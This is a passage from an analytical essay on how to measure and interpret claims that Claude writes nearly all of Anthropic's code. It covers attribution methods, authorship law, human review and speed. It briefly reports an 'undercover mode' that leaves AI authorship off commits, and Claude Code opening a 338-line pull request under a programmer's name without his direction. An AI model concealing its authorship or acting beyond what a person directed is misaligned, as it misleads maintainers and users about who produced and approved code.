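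Comparisons between tools need even more care. Amplifying warns that an agent that signs everything by default will appear far more widely used than one that barely signs, even if people use the two equally. AgentPack, a dataset of signed edits from 2025 that Amplifying uses as a check, has 1.07 million from Claude Code and 670,000 from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of that lead may reflect how consistently Claude Code signs its edits. AgentPack relies on the same kinds of signature as Amplifying, so the two could agree closely and both miss the same unsigned work.

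Signatures are a particularly weak check for Anthropic's own public code. The company accidentally released Claude Code's source in March 2026, and press accounts of it, including DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* and one by the security company Trend Micro, describe an "undercover mode" that leaves signs of AI authorship off staff commits to public projects.

### Accepted lines and accepted characters

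Another approach counts code when a user accepts it. The accepted-lines total on Claude Code's dashboards works this way, so it can include code that users later delete. Yet *Claude Code usage analytics*, Anthropic's help page for customers, says accepted lines measure "the actual code your team incorporates into their work". A manager who read only that page could easily mistake them for lines that ended up in the product.

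Programmers accept code for reasons other than wanting to keep it. The study *Reading between the lines* (2024) gives two examples from an earlier generation of AI coding tools, which suggest code as a programmer types. If the tool shows its suggestion in a single colour, a programmer may accept it only to read it with the usual colour-coding. If the tool offers one line at a time, the programmer may accept several in a row before judging them together. In both cases, the programmer does much of the checking and editing after the click that the dashboard counts.

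A product called Git AI tries to get around this by having Claude Code record its own lines as it writes them, then tracking those lines through review, merging and later deletion. In what look like sample figures on its website, 4,200 of 12,000 generated lines are committed, 2,400 are merged, and 1,000 remain 30 days later. Real projects will differ, but a count of accepted lines belongs near the start of that sequence and a count of merged lines near the end. Recording authorship at the start also avoids having to infer it later from matching text, though it only covers people who have the software installed.

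Google used to measure characters. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the AI share of code as:

accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)

Chandra and Tabachnyk put the AI share at 50% in June 2024, which meant that Google's engineers were accepting as many characters from AI as they typed. The formula excludes pasted text. If an engineer types 400 characters, accepts 600 from AI and pastes 1,000 from another file, the AI share is 60%, although AI supplied only 30% of the text added. Chandra and Tabachnyk called the percentage of characters a "rough measure of impact", which seems fair.

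Code that is accepted from Claude and later deleted can raise the AI share under Google's formula, as the invented PR illustrates. Suppose every countable line has 40 characters, and the programmer retyped the 15 rewritten lines in full. Together with the 15 lines typed from scratch, that makes 1,200 typed characters. The programmer accepted 135 lines from Claude, or 5,400 characters, so the AI share is 5,400 out of 6,600, or 82%. Now suppose the programmer had also accepted another 165 lines from Claude and deleted them because they didn't work. The accepted characters would rise to 12,000 and the AI share to 91%, but the merged PR would be the same.

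Under this formula, AI's share goes up when it produces code that people throw away. Google also tracked how often engineers accepted suggestions, which was 37% of the time. That rate would reveal a tool whose suggestions were obviously bad, but not code that looked fine at first and had to be deleted an hour later.

The formula suited a tool that completed lines of code as people typed. It is less useful for an agent like Claude Code, because the user types instructions instead of code. For someone who works as Cherny does, the denominator includes no typed characters, so the AI share is 100% whether he keeps everything Claude writes or deletes half of it.

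### Guessing from the code itself

Someone who has only the finished code can try to tell from its style whether AI wrote it. In the best-known attempt, *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions by US developers in open-source projects on GitHub. Python is a widely used programming language, and a function is a named block of code that does one job.

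The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on functions whose origin they already knew. For human examples they relied mainly on functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They then had one AI model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. This produced pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. Without the pairing, the human examples might have been mostly scientific software and the AI examples mostly web pages, and the classifier might have learned to tell science from web pages.

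Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues ran the classifier on about five million functions from 31 million commits between 2019 and 2024. The commits came from about 100,000 developers in the United States and samples of developers in five other countries. They kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025). This leaves out small repairs to existing functions, which make up a good deal of ordinary programming. Because the unit is the function, one with five lines counts as much as one with a hundred.

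On test examples it had not seen in training, the classifier scored an AUC of 0.96. This means that, given one AI-written function and one human-written function at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The paper also gives an "average rate of true positives" of 0.95, which suggests that the classifier catches about 95% of AI-written functions. The main text doesn't give a false-alarm rate, the proportion of human-written functions wrongly flagged as AI-written.

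The false-alarm rate matters because most of the functions were still human work, so even a modest rate would add a lot to AI's total. The researchers corrected for it. In the earlier version, Daniotti and colleagues give the formula:

AI share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the catch rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a number invented for this example. If the classifier flags 35% of functions, the estimate is (35 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), or 29%. The formula reverses the arithmetic in the earlier table of missed and wrongly credited lines. Anthropic could correct its figure the same way if it knew how often its pipeline made each kind of mistake.

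The correction depends on the classifier's error rates, which were measured on test examples. Daniotti and colleagues found that the classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and on code from real conversations with AI, although retraining on the newer models' code helped. If the classifier in the invented case actually caught 80% of AI-written functions instead of 95%, flagging the same 35% of functions would imply an AI share of 36%. Mixed authorship is another difficulty, because each training example was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, while many real functions are started by one and finished by the other.

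Still, the classifier does seem to be detecting AI-written code. Its estimate for the United States was about zero in 2020, before AI coding tools were available, and climbed sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A gradual change in programming style would be unlikely to produce jumps at those times.

The 29% and Krieger's claim cover different periods and different code, so the 29% shouldn't be used against him. The abstract introduces the figure with the word "currently", but the data stop at the end of 2024, about two months before Anthropic released Claude Code and thirteen months before Krieger spoke. In those thirteen months, Cherny stopped writing code by hand altogether. The study also covers open-source Python by all kinds of developers, some of whom used no AI, while Krieger was talking about Anthropic's products. Most of Anthropic's code is private, so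 outside researchers can't run a classifier on it to check his claim.

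## What "written by Claude" means when a person directs the work

Matching lines, counting signatures and classifying finished code are ways to find out where a program's text came from. But someone who says "I wrote this program" may mean that they produced its text, that they decided what it should do and how, or that they are responsible if it goes wrong. When people typed their own code, one person usually did all three, so the ambiguity rarely mattered. With Claude Code, Claude can produce the text while a person makes the decisions or is responsible for the result.

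Attribution records only who produced the text, and people can still be responsible for what happens to it. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said that Claude Code had been "100% written by Claude Code" for more than six months. That period includes 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the product's source code. Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson blaming the leak on "human error" in packaging the release.

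Cherny also told Platformer that typing code used to take perhaps half his day. He spent the other half on things like talking to users, planning and debugging. Claude may do some of that work too, but the percentage of lines it writes doesn't measure how much.

### The argument and the compiler

The headline that Claude writes all the code rests on a short argument:

1. Claude produced the text of the lines.
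2. Whoever produces the text of code writes that code.
3. So Claude wrote the code.

The factual claim about who produced the text seems to be true for people who work the way Cherny does. Compilers are a problem for the seemingly obvious premise that producing the text amounts to writing the code. A compiler turns source code, which programmers normally work with, into instructions that a computer's processor can run, and hardly anyone types those instructions by hand.

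In his February interview with Amodei, Patel objected that "compilers write all the lines of software". He meant that a count of lines doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. The example also undermines the premise that whatever produces a program's text wrote the program. By that standard, compilers would have written nearly every program in use and people almost none, but nobody describes programs that way.

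Amodei agreed with Patel and laid out a five-point scale. AI first writes 90% of the code, then all of it. Next, it does 90% of software engineers' tasks, including testing features and writing memos, and then all of the tasks they do today. Finally, demand for software engineers falls by 90%. Krieger's "effectively 100%" is only the second point.

Cherny's history of programming strengthens the compiler objection. He told Platformer that his grandfather programmed on punch cards in the Soviet Union. Later programmers wrote machine code, then assembly (a more readable form of it), then languages such as JavaScript and Python, and now "you talk to the agent". If talking to an agent is the latest form of programming, the person talking to it is the programmer. That is a good argument that Cherny's job is still programming, but it fits badly with describing the code as "100% written by Claude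 Code".

The best reply to Patel is that the source code leaves a compiler very little to decide. If the source code is written to refuse a customer's 101st request, any correct compiler will produce a program that refuses it. The compiler chooses details such as where in the processor to keep a number, which can affect the program's speed but normally not its results.

A prompt leaves much more open. Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on the law of AI products, gives the example "build a rate limiting module for the API". A rate limiter stops any one customer from sending a service too many requests. The prompt doesn't specify how many is too many, whether to count by customer or by network address, or what should happen to someone over the limit. Claude has to decide all of that, so two people who enter the same prompt may get modules that turn away different customers.

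The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, have made a similar distinction. In *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation for version 7.0, they asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming any AI tool they had used, but not to list basic tools such as editors or the gcc compiler. In an earlier debate, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, one developer proposed a "Generated-by" tag for both AI models and older tools such as Coccinelle, which makes mechanical edits to code. Another preferred the existing "Co-developed-by" tag.

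So Claude Code is more than a compiler. But the reply to Patel relies on the decisions Claude makes, and if decisions are what matter, producing the text is not enough to count as writing the code. The argument would need a different premise, perhaps that whoever makes the decisions behind the text writes the code. Showing that Claude wrote the code would then require showing that Claude made those decisions, which the AI share does not measure.

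Claude would differ from a compiler even if its output were predictable. Suppose Anthropic removed all randomness from Claude, so that the same prompt always produced the same rate limiter. The prompt still wouldn't specify what happens to a customer over the limit. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a report on when people can claim AI output as their own work, likewise judges authorship by how much control a person had, not by whether anyone could have predicted the result.

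### From dictation to Claude prompting Claude

People who ask an AI tool to write a rate limiter may specify what they want in more or less detail, but the AI share of the new lines can be 100% in every case.

The first has injured her wrist, so she dictates the code line by line and Claude Code puts it in the file. Claude chooses at most the spacing, but line matching would still count all of the code as written by Claude.

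A second programmer uses autocomplete. He chooses the file and the function, the editor suggests the next line, and he reads it and presses Tab to accept it. The tool picked the wording, but he had already narrowed the choice to a few sensible possibilities. Under a formula like Google's, every character of the accepted line counts as written by AI. A Linux contributor, however, may not need to mention the tool, because the kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* exempts typing aids for "identifier completion, common boilerplate or trivial pattern completion".

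Someone else might hand Claude a two-page design that limits each customer to 100 requests a minute, specifies where to store the counts so that a restart doesn't erase them, and names every function. Claude still has to decide how each function works inside, and probably what to do in situations the design doesn't cover, such as the storage failing.

With a bug report, the person may decide very little. Suppose a customer complains, "I got locked out after two clicks," and a programmer pastes the complaint into Claude Code and adds "fix this". She has decided that the complaint deserves a fix, but Claude has to find the cause and decide what a fix would be. If each click sends 50 requests, Claude could raise the request limit, stop counting some of the requests, or change the web page to send fewer. Any of these might take only a few lines of code, but they would affect the company's other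 customers differently.

Cherny has described leaving even more for Claude to decide. *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he told a conference in June 2026 that the user no longer prompts Claude: "It's actually another Claude that does the prompting." He said he was managing a few hundred agents that morning and had tens of thousands on some days. Claude had also begun looking through GitHub and X for things to build, and he often woke to find it had acted on several ideas. In a setup like that, Claude could add a rate limiter without anyone having asked for one.

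Anthropic says that at Ramp, one of its customers, automations now start more agent sessions than people do. But people there may still decide as much as before, because an automation can follow detailed instructions that somebody wrote in advance.

In *The Attribution Problem*, the programmer kody-w describes a case in which he made no decisions about the code. Claude Code wrote 338 lines for somebody else's open-source project and opened a pull request from his account. The project merged it on 25 January 2026, and he found out weeks later when someone mentioned it. The pull request description said "Generated with Claude Code", but the commit history named him as the author because Claude Code had used the name and email address set up on his computer. The history therefore credits him for code he didn't direct, just as line matching would credit Claude for code that somebody dictated.

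The AI share is 100% in each of these cases, but they differ in how many decisions the person leaves open. Suppose a rate limiter involves 20 decisions that a customer or another programmer might notice. Claude would make none of them when taking dictation, perhaps five when working from the two-page design, and perhaps 18 when working from Evren's one-line prompt.

None of the percentages that Anthropic's people quoted accounts for open decisions, which are hard to count because there is no agreed way to say where one ends and the next begins. Decisions also vary greatly in importance. Choosing which customers to lock out matters more than choosing 20 variable names, so a plain count of decisions would mislead much as a count of lines does.

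The finished code doesn't show who decided what, either. The line `limit = 100` looks the same whether the programmer asked for 100 or Claude picked it. A record of the session would show whether she had mentioned the number, but if she hadn't, it might not show whether she later agreed with it or never noticed it. In a well-organised codebase, earlier decisions also settle many questions before anyone writes a prompt. Software can count a company's merged lines automatically, but counting decisions would mean reading the sessions and judging each one. Counting prompts is easier, but a single prompt can settle ten decisions or none.

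Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that some companies have started documenting their engineers' contributions because they aren't sure they can claim copyright in AI-written code. (Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and having AI write it.) Ivy Estoesta, a lawyer at Sterne Kessler, said that some of the firm's clients were drawing up rules on AI use with copyright in mind. A company might use such records to persuade a judge that a person shaped the code, but the records don't show what percentage of it AI wrote.

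### Who counts as the author

Institutions use different tests to decide whom to name as an author. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees many open-source projects, has an unofficial draft of guidance for contributors called *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*. It tells them to name the person who "made the substantive creative choices". That person is the author even if an AI tool drafted a whole function, as long as they selected, edited, reviewed and integrated it. Projects may also list Claude as a co-author, but only to record where the code came from, not to make a legal claim.

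The U.S. Copyright Office asks whether a person controlled the expression, meaning the work's particular form rather than its ideas. US law allows an author to use a machine. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the subject, arranged the costume and made other creative choices, even though a camera produced the picture. Dictated code would probably meet the test for a similar reason. In a 1991 case about maps, a court treated the man who had directed a printer in detail as the author, since the printer had only carried out his instructions. The court required the process to be "rote or mechanical transcription".

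But the Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology then available, prompts alone didn't give users enough control to make them authors. To illustrate, it asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was several lines long but didn't specify the cat's breed, size or pose, so the system "filled in the gaps", including by adding a human hand to hold the newspaper.

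The Office didn't think that revising a prompt many times makes someone the author of the output, because each attempt only produces another chance result. It also rejected the idea that picking a preferred output is enough. People can still claim any work of their own that remains visible in the output, and any creative changes or arrangement they add. The Office suggested that systems that rewrite prompts automatically might give users less control. If so, Cherny's arrangement, in which one Claude prompts another, would be an even weaker case for human authorship.

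If the programmer with the two-page design reviews Claude's code and commits it unchanged, who counts as its author depends on the rule for attributing code.

| Rule | What it looks for | Result for this commit |
|---|---|---|
| Line matching | Text that also appears in a Claude Code session | 100% Claude |
| Apache Software Foundation draft | The person who made the substantive creative choices | The programmer is the author |
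| U.S. Copyright Office | Human control over the expression | Probably no human author |
| Linux kernel documentation | A person who takes full responsibility | The programmer signs off |

Apache and the Copyright Office differ partly because they consider different decisions. A limit of 100 requests a minute is an idea, and copyright doesn't protect ideas. The programmer could make every decision her customers notice and still have no copyright in the code, because Claude chose how to express them. The Linux rule requires a person to review the code and take responsibility for it, whoever made the choices, because an AI agent may not sign off a contribution.

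The Copyright Office's row includes "probably" because the Office published its report a month before Anthropic released Claude Code, and said that it might reach a different conclusion if tools gave users more control. A design that names every function arguably constrains the code more than the Office's example prompt constrained its picture of a cat. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had already told the Office that sufficiently detailed prompts should be enough for authorship.

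The courts haven't settled whether programmers have copyright in code they direct an AI to write. The leading US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture that the applicant said a machine had made with no human contribution. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in March 2026, and when Evren wrote that spring, no court had applied the human-authorship rule to code from an AI coding tool. Evren guessed that programmers probably have copyright in modules they substantially redirected, and probably not in code they accepted word for word. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, points out that the popular belief that AI works have no copyright comes largely from US cases. He argues that if the belief were right, a great deal of commercial software would already be in the public domain.

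This became a practical question for Anthropic when the Claude Code source leaked. The company sent takedown notices to sites that had copied the code, and those notices depend on its owning the copyright. In *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, quoted Cherny and Krieger on how much of the code Claude wrote. He noted that under the Copyright Office's approach, a program made entirely by prompting might have no copyright. Lee thinks the Office is wrong, but he called it "a really bad idea" for a company to boast, before the courts have ruled, that all its programs are 100% vibe coded.

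Anthropic may still hold copyright in much of the leaked code. The 512,000 lines could include code that people typed before Claude took over the writing, and the company could also claim copyright in the way its engineers arranged or changed Claude's work. For that second claim, it would have to show what its engineers decided, and the other side would likely quote "100% written by Claude" in response.

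## How much human prompting, correction and review the figure leaves out

In one example, a rate limiter locks a customer out after two clicks because each click sends 50 requests to a service that allows 100 a minute. A programmer fixes the problem with Claude Code, and a colleague reviews the fix. People act at seven points between the customer's complaint and the merge.

| Stage | What the people do | Effect on Claude's share of the lines |
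|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | The programmer picks this complaint from a list of thirty | None |
| Specifying | She decides that the limit stays at 100 and the page must send fewer requests | None |
| Prompting | She types three sentences into Claude Code | None |
| Correcting midway | Claude starts raising the limit for everyone, and she stops it | None |
| Editing by hand | She rewrites the one-line message that locked-out customers see | Lowers it |
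| Reviewing | Her colleague reads the change and asks for a test, which Claude writes | Raises it |
| Approving | The colleague accepts the change, and she merges it | None |

Claude gets credit for 79 of the 80 lines in the merged change, or 99%. Only the rewritten message lowered its share, and under the method Anthropic sells to customers, a hand edit counts only if it changes more than a fifth of the line. The colleague's review raised Claude's share slightly, from 59 of 60 lines to 79 of 80, because Claude wrote the test he asked for.

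If the programmer had pasted in the complaint and merged Claude's code without reviewing it, Claude's share would have been 100%, just one percentage point higher than it was for the change that two people had thought about.

Anthropic has published measurements for several of these stages. They come from different months and different groups of people, and none covers only the product teams Krieger was talking about.

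### Choosing and specifying

The most detailed evidence about Anthropic's staff dates from August 2025, six months before Krieger's remark. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published that December, draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts of employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August. About half of the respondents had answered a post on the company's internal chat. The researchers recruited the rest by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, of whom 64 replied. The survey wasn't anonymous, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have described Claude too favourably, or been more likely to reply if they had strong opinions about it.

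The interviewees mostly did the early stages of the work themselves, and said they didn't use Claude for high-level thinking or for design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. They were more willing to hand over work that was easy to check or boring. One described a "cold start problem" that arises because engineers know a lot about their team's code that Claude doesn't, and putting it all in a prompt can take longer than making the change themselves.

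The proportion of transcripts in which employees used Claude Code to design or plan code rose from 1% in February 2025 to about 10% in August. That doesn't mean Claude was making the final decisions, since a person can ask for a plan and reject it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) directly estimates which decisions users make and which Claude makes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These people include lawyers, managers and scientists as well as programmers, so the results may not hold for Anthropic's staff.

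A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. It then classified each decision as made by the person or by Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

In a session with ten decisions of each kind, the person would make nine of the twenty, possibly without typing any code. This is about as close as anyone has come to counting decisions instead of lines, though it weights trivial and crucial decisions equally.

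The study also captures little of what happens outside a session. The programmer picked her complaint from a list of thirty before she opened Claude Code, so that choice would probably not appear in the transcript. Missing such choices makes people's share of the planning look smaller than it was. But Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person taking turns with it, and described that as a substantial part of all activity. Including it would presumably raise Claude's share of the decisions.

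### Prompting and correcting

In its staff study, Anthropic found that the average number of messages employees sent per Claude Code transcript fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August. Over the same period, the longest run of actions, such as editing a file or running a command, that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The average difficulty of the tasks also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

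Employees could send fewer messages per session and still send more per day. Someone who went from ten sessions a day to twenty would have sent 82 messages a day instead of 62. The researchers sampled transcripts in a way that shows changes in the mix of work but not in its volume, so the study can't show whether employees spent less of their day directing Claude.

A person can also contribute a lot in a short session. The sessions from users at large also had about four turns each, and in that study Anthropic had Claude rate how much the user seemed to know about the task. Claude typically took about five actions after a prompt from a novice and 12 after one from an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices the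 case it gets wrong.

Sessions with novices ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success meant that Claude judged the user to have achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. The comparison used sessions from the same month with similar kinds of work of similar value. It is imperfect because Claude rated expertise from the same transcript that recorded how the session went, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Still, the gap is large, and it would be hard to explain if the user hardly mattered once Claude had started.

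*When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 article with the figure of more than 80%, reported that the rate at which Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task had fallen steadily for a year, even on the hardest work. The article doesn't give that rate. It does report that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, reached 76% in May 2026.

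In one task of this kind, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Over about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix.

Another instance of Claude scored the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The rate-limiter session failed by that standard because the programmer had to stop Claude once, even though the fix worked. The remaining 24% therefore probably includes many sessions that ended well with some help.

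The scoring can also be too generous. A judge that reads transcripts will miss a fault that someone discovers the following week. If the programmer hadn't noticed Claude raising the limit for everyone, the transcript would have contained no correction, and the session might have counted as a success. A Claude judge may also miss the mistakes Claude made while writing the code. These problems affect the level of the scores more than their trend, unless people have become less careful about checking.

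The 76% was 50 points higher than six months earlier, so the success rate on these tasks was about 26% in November 2025. Cherny stopped editing code by hand that month, which brought his AI share to 100%. Yet roughly three in four of the company's most open-ended sessions at the time either needed correcting or didn't clearly succeed. Cherny's own sessions may have gone better than most. But people can stop typing code long before Claude stops needing their corrections, because they can make those corrections in English.

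Krieger spoke about halfway between those two dates. If progress was steady, Claude was by then getting through about half of the most open-ended sessions without correction. Routine work, which makes up much of any product, presumably went better.

### Handing work over entirely

In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Much of the time, then, they were working with Claude rather than handing tasks over to it.

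The range is wide because of the survey's design. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, asked people to predict how much they would be able to delegate in twelve months and offered five bands, the lowest being 0–20%. The question about the present seems to have used the same bands, so someone who could delegate nothing would have ticked the same box as someone who could delegate almost a fifth of their job.

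Respondents also differed on whether "fully delegate" meant that the work needed no checking or only a light check. Under the strict reading, an engineer who has Claude write all of her code but reads every line before merging it fully delegates nothing, so a low answer is compatible with a very high AI share. In September 2025, a month after the survey, Amodei said Claude wrote 70 to 90% of Anthropic's code.

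A developer commenting on Greenblatt's LessWrong post said that Claude Code wrote more than 90% of his lines, but that most of the time it acted as "a more heavily automated keyboard", doing what he told it under fairly close supervision. He estimated that perhaps 10% of the time it did something interesting on its own and the result reached production without heavy rewriting.

His 90% and 10% describe the same code. Both were one person's rough guesses, and "interesting" is subjective, but he was well placed to know how closely he had been supervising. His account also fits the staff study, in which engineers used Claude constantly but handed little work over to it entirely.

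But this account dates from the autumn of 2025, and the human part has shrunk since. The rise from 26% to 76% on open-ended tasks came after he wrote it. Cherny has also since said that he no longer prompts Claude himself, because another Claude does it. In the June article, Anthropic quoted one of its employees, who had not written any code for about five months.

The June article also describes a test of whether Claude could take over some of the work of directing a session. Anthropic researchers found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a person working on an open-ended problem had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model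 in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The researchers had picked these moments because the person went wrong. When they repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, the models did better than the person only about 20% of the time. Claude could often have improved on a bad step, but rarely on a good one. For the programmer with the rate limiter, that suggests Claude might soon catch some of her bad decisions without being a good substitute for her better ones.

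OpenAI reports a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often, but people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Both companies describe people handing over the middle of the process first and keeping the beginning and the end.

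Outsiders have had some chance to check Anthropic's account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually good access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. So readers still have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of how much its people do.

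### Google DeepMind's 88%

Krieger's claim does not include a figure for how much human involvement the code needed, but Google DeepMind, a rival AI lab, has published one that comes close. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

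Krieger said who produced the text, while the 88% measures how often a person had to help. The 88% was reported with a statement about who produced the text, so readers can see how far apart the two measures are. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in a month. AI could type every line while people steer 88 of the changes. The AI share would be 100%, but AI would have made only 12% of the changes by itself. For Anthropic's products in February, the public has a figure for how much of the code AI produced, but none for how many changes it made without human help.

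Whether 12% is a lot depends on what counts as steering. If an opening prompt is enough, the 12% of changes made without steering must be ones that nobody asked for individually, perhaps because an automation started them, and one change in eight would be a lot. If steering means stepping in after the agent has started, the agents seldom finished a change without help.

The 88% figure probably doesn't count reviewing as contributing. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three quarters of new code across Google, and human developers then review it. If DeepMind does the same, and reviewing counted as contributing, the figure should be close to 100%. On this reading, the 88% understates how often people are involved, because someone also reads the other 12% before it merges.

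The 88% can be consistent with Anthropic's 76% success rate on its hardest tasks, because Anthropic was counting sessions and a single change can take several. If each session has a 76% chance of needing no correction, and a change takes five sessions, only about 25% of changes will get through without correction.

Google DeepMind's figure is also a yes-or-no count. A change that needed one sentence from a person and a change that needed two days of rewriting both count toward the 88%. It would be more useful to know how much of people's time each change took. The programmer with the rate limiter could probably estimate that, but not from her company's dashboard.

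Google's 12% can't be assumed to apply to Anthropic, because it dates from eight months after Krieger spoke and Google's engineers work mostly with Google's own Gemini models. The Decoder does note a report that some DeepMind staff may use Claude Code. The nearest figure Anthropic has given, which Campbell reported in September, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Leading research requires more of Claude than finishing a code change without help, so the two percentages don't show which lab has automated more. In both companies, the share of work that AI does on its own is far below the share of code that it writes.

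### Reviewing and approving

Engineers can have AI write all of their code and still spend the day reading code. One engineer in the staff study told Anthropic in August 2025 that the job had become at least 70% reviewing and revising code instead of writing new code. The company was merging much less code then than it does now.

Merged lines have risen eightfold since 2024, so if an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code then, the same work would now take eight hours at the same pace. At a hypothetical 400 lines an hour, reading one of Krieger's routine PRs of 2,000 to 3,000 lines would take 5 to 7.5 hours.

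In June, Anthropic wrote that human code review had become a new bottleneck as more code moved around the company. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team in the office of Google's chief technology officer whose bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. By October, Hale (*AI agents are great at writing new code*, 2026) was calling review the next bottleneck for companies that use AI agents.

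Krieger's answer in February was to have Claude act as a hostile reviewer. By June, an automated Claude reviewer was checking every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before it could merge.

Anthropic tested the automated reviewer by running it on old code changes. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai.

Catching a third is better than it may sound, because those bugs had all got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. The tool would have been a worthwhile addition to human review. The test is less informative about whether Claude could replace human reviewers. Suppose people had caught another 900 bugs over the same period, before they could cause incidents. Claude might have caught nearly all of those or only half, and a test on the 90 that escaped can't show which.

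Finding a bug in an experiment is also different from preventing it. Engineers will soon ignore a reviewer that raises ten false alarms for each real fault, and the test result doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

People wrote most of the bugs in the test, or at least Anthropic presents them as mistakes that its engineers had missed. Claude may have more trouble finding its own bugs. If it misunderstands how a rate limiter should treat customers in different time zones, it may write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason. Giving the reviewer different instructions from the writer should help. So should running the program and its tests, because a failed test doesn't depend on anyone's understanding.

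Human reviewers have weaknesses too. An engineer in the staff study recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented but inexperienced colleague might suggest. Recognising the danger took experience, and some engineers worried that they would lose that judgement if they stopped writing code. Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. Others weren't worried, and one said that the skills would come back if he ever needed them.

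Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all of them agreed. Anthropic expected it to become better than human code within a year, and predicted that once the two were equal, people would stop writing code entirely and only review it. In February 2026, then, reviewers were probably still checking code that many of them considered slightly below the company's standard, and much more of it than before.

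Reviewers will be tempted to skim that much code. If the colleague had approved the first 60 lines of the rate-limiter change after a glance, Claude's share would have been 98% instead of 99%. None of the February percentages measures how much of the merged code a person had read.

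## What the share of code says about speed

Ten days after Krieger's remark, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding Anthropic up by 15–20% in total, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He gave the estimate in the same interview with Patel in which he laid out his five-point scale. By his account, Anthropic had reached the first point on that scale, with AI writing 90% of the lines of code, and was working at most 20% faster.

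Amodei's estimate of the speed-up also rose much faster than his figure for Claude's share of code. Between September and February, the share went from 70–90% to 90%, while his estimate of the speed-up at least tripled over roughly the same months. He gave the speed estimates off the cuff (he said "maybe, I don't know" while giving one), but a share this close to 100% can't rise much further, however much the models improve.

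### When AI takes over the typing

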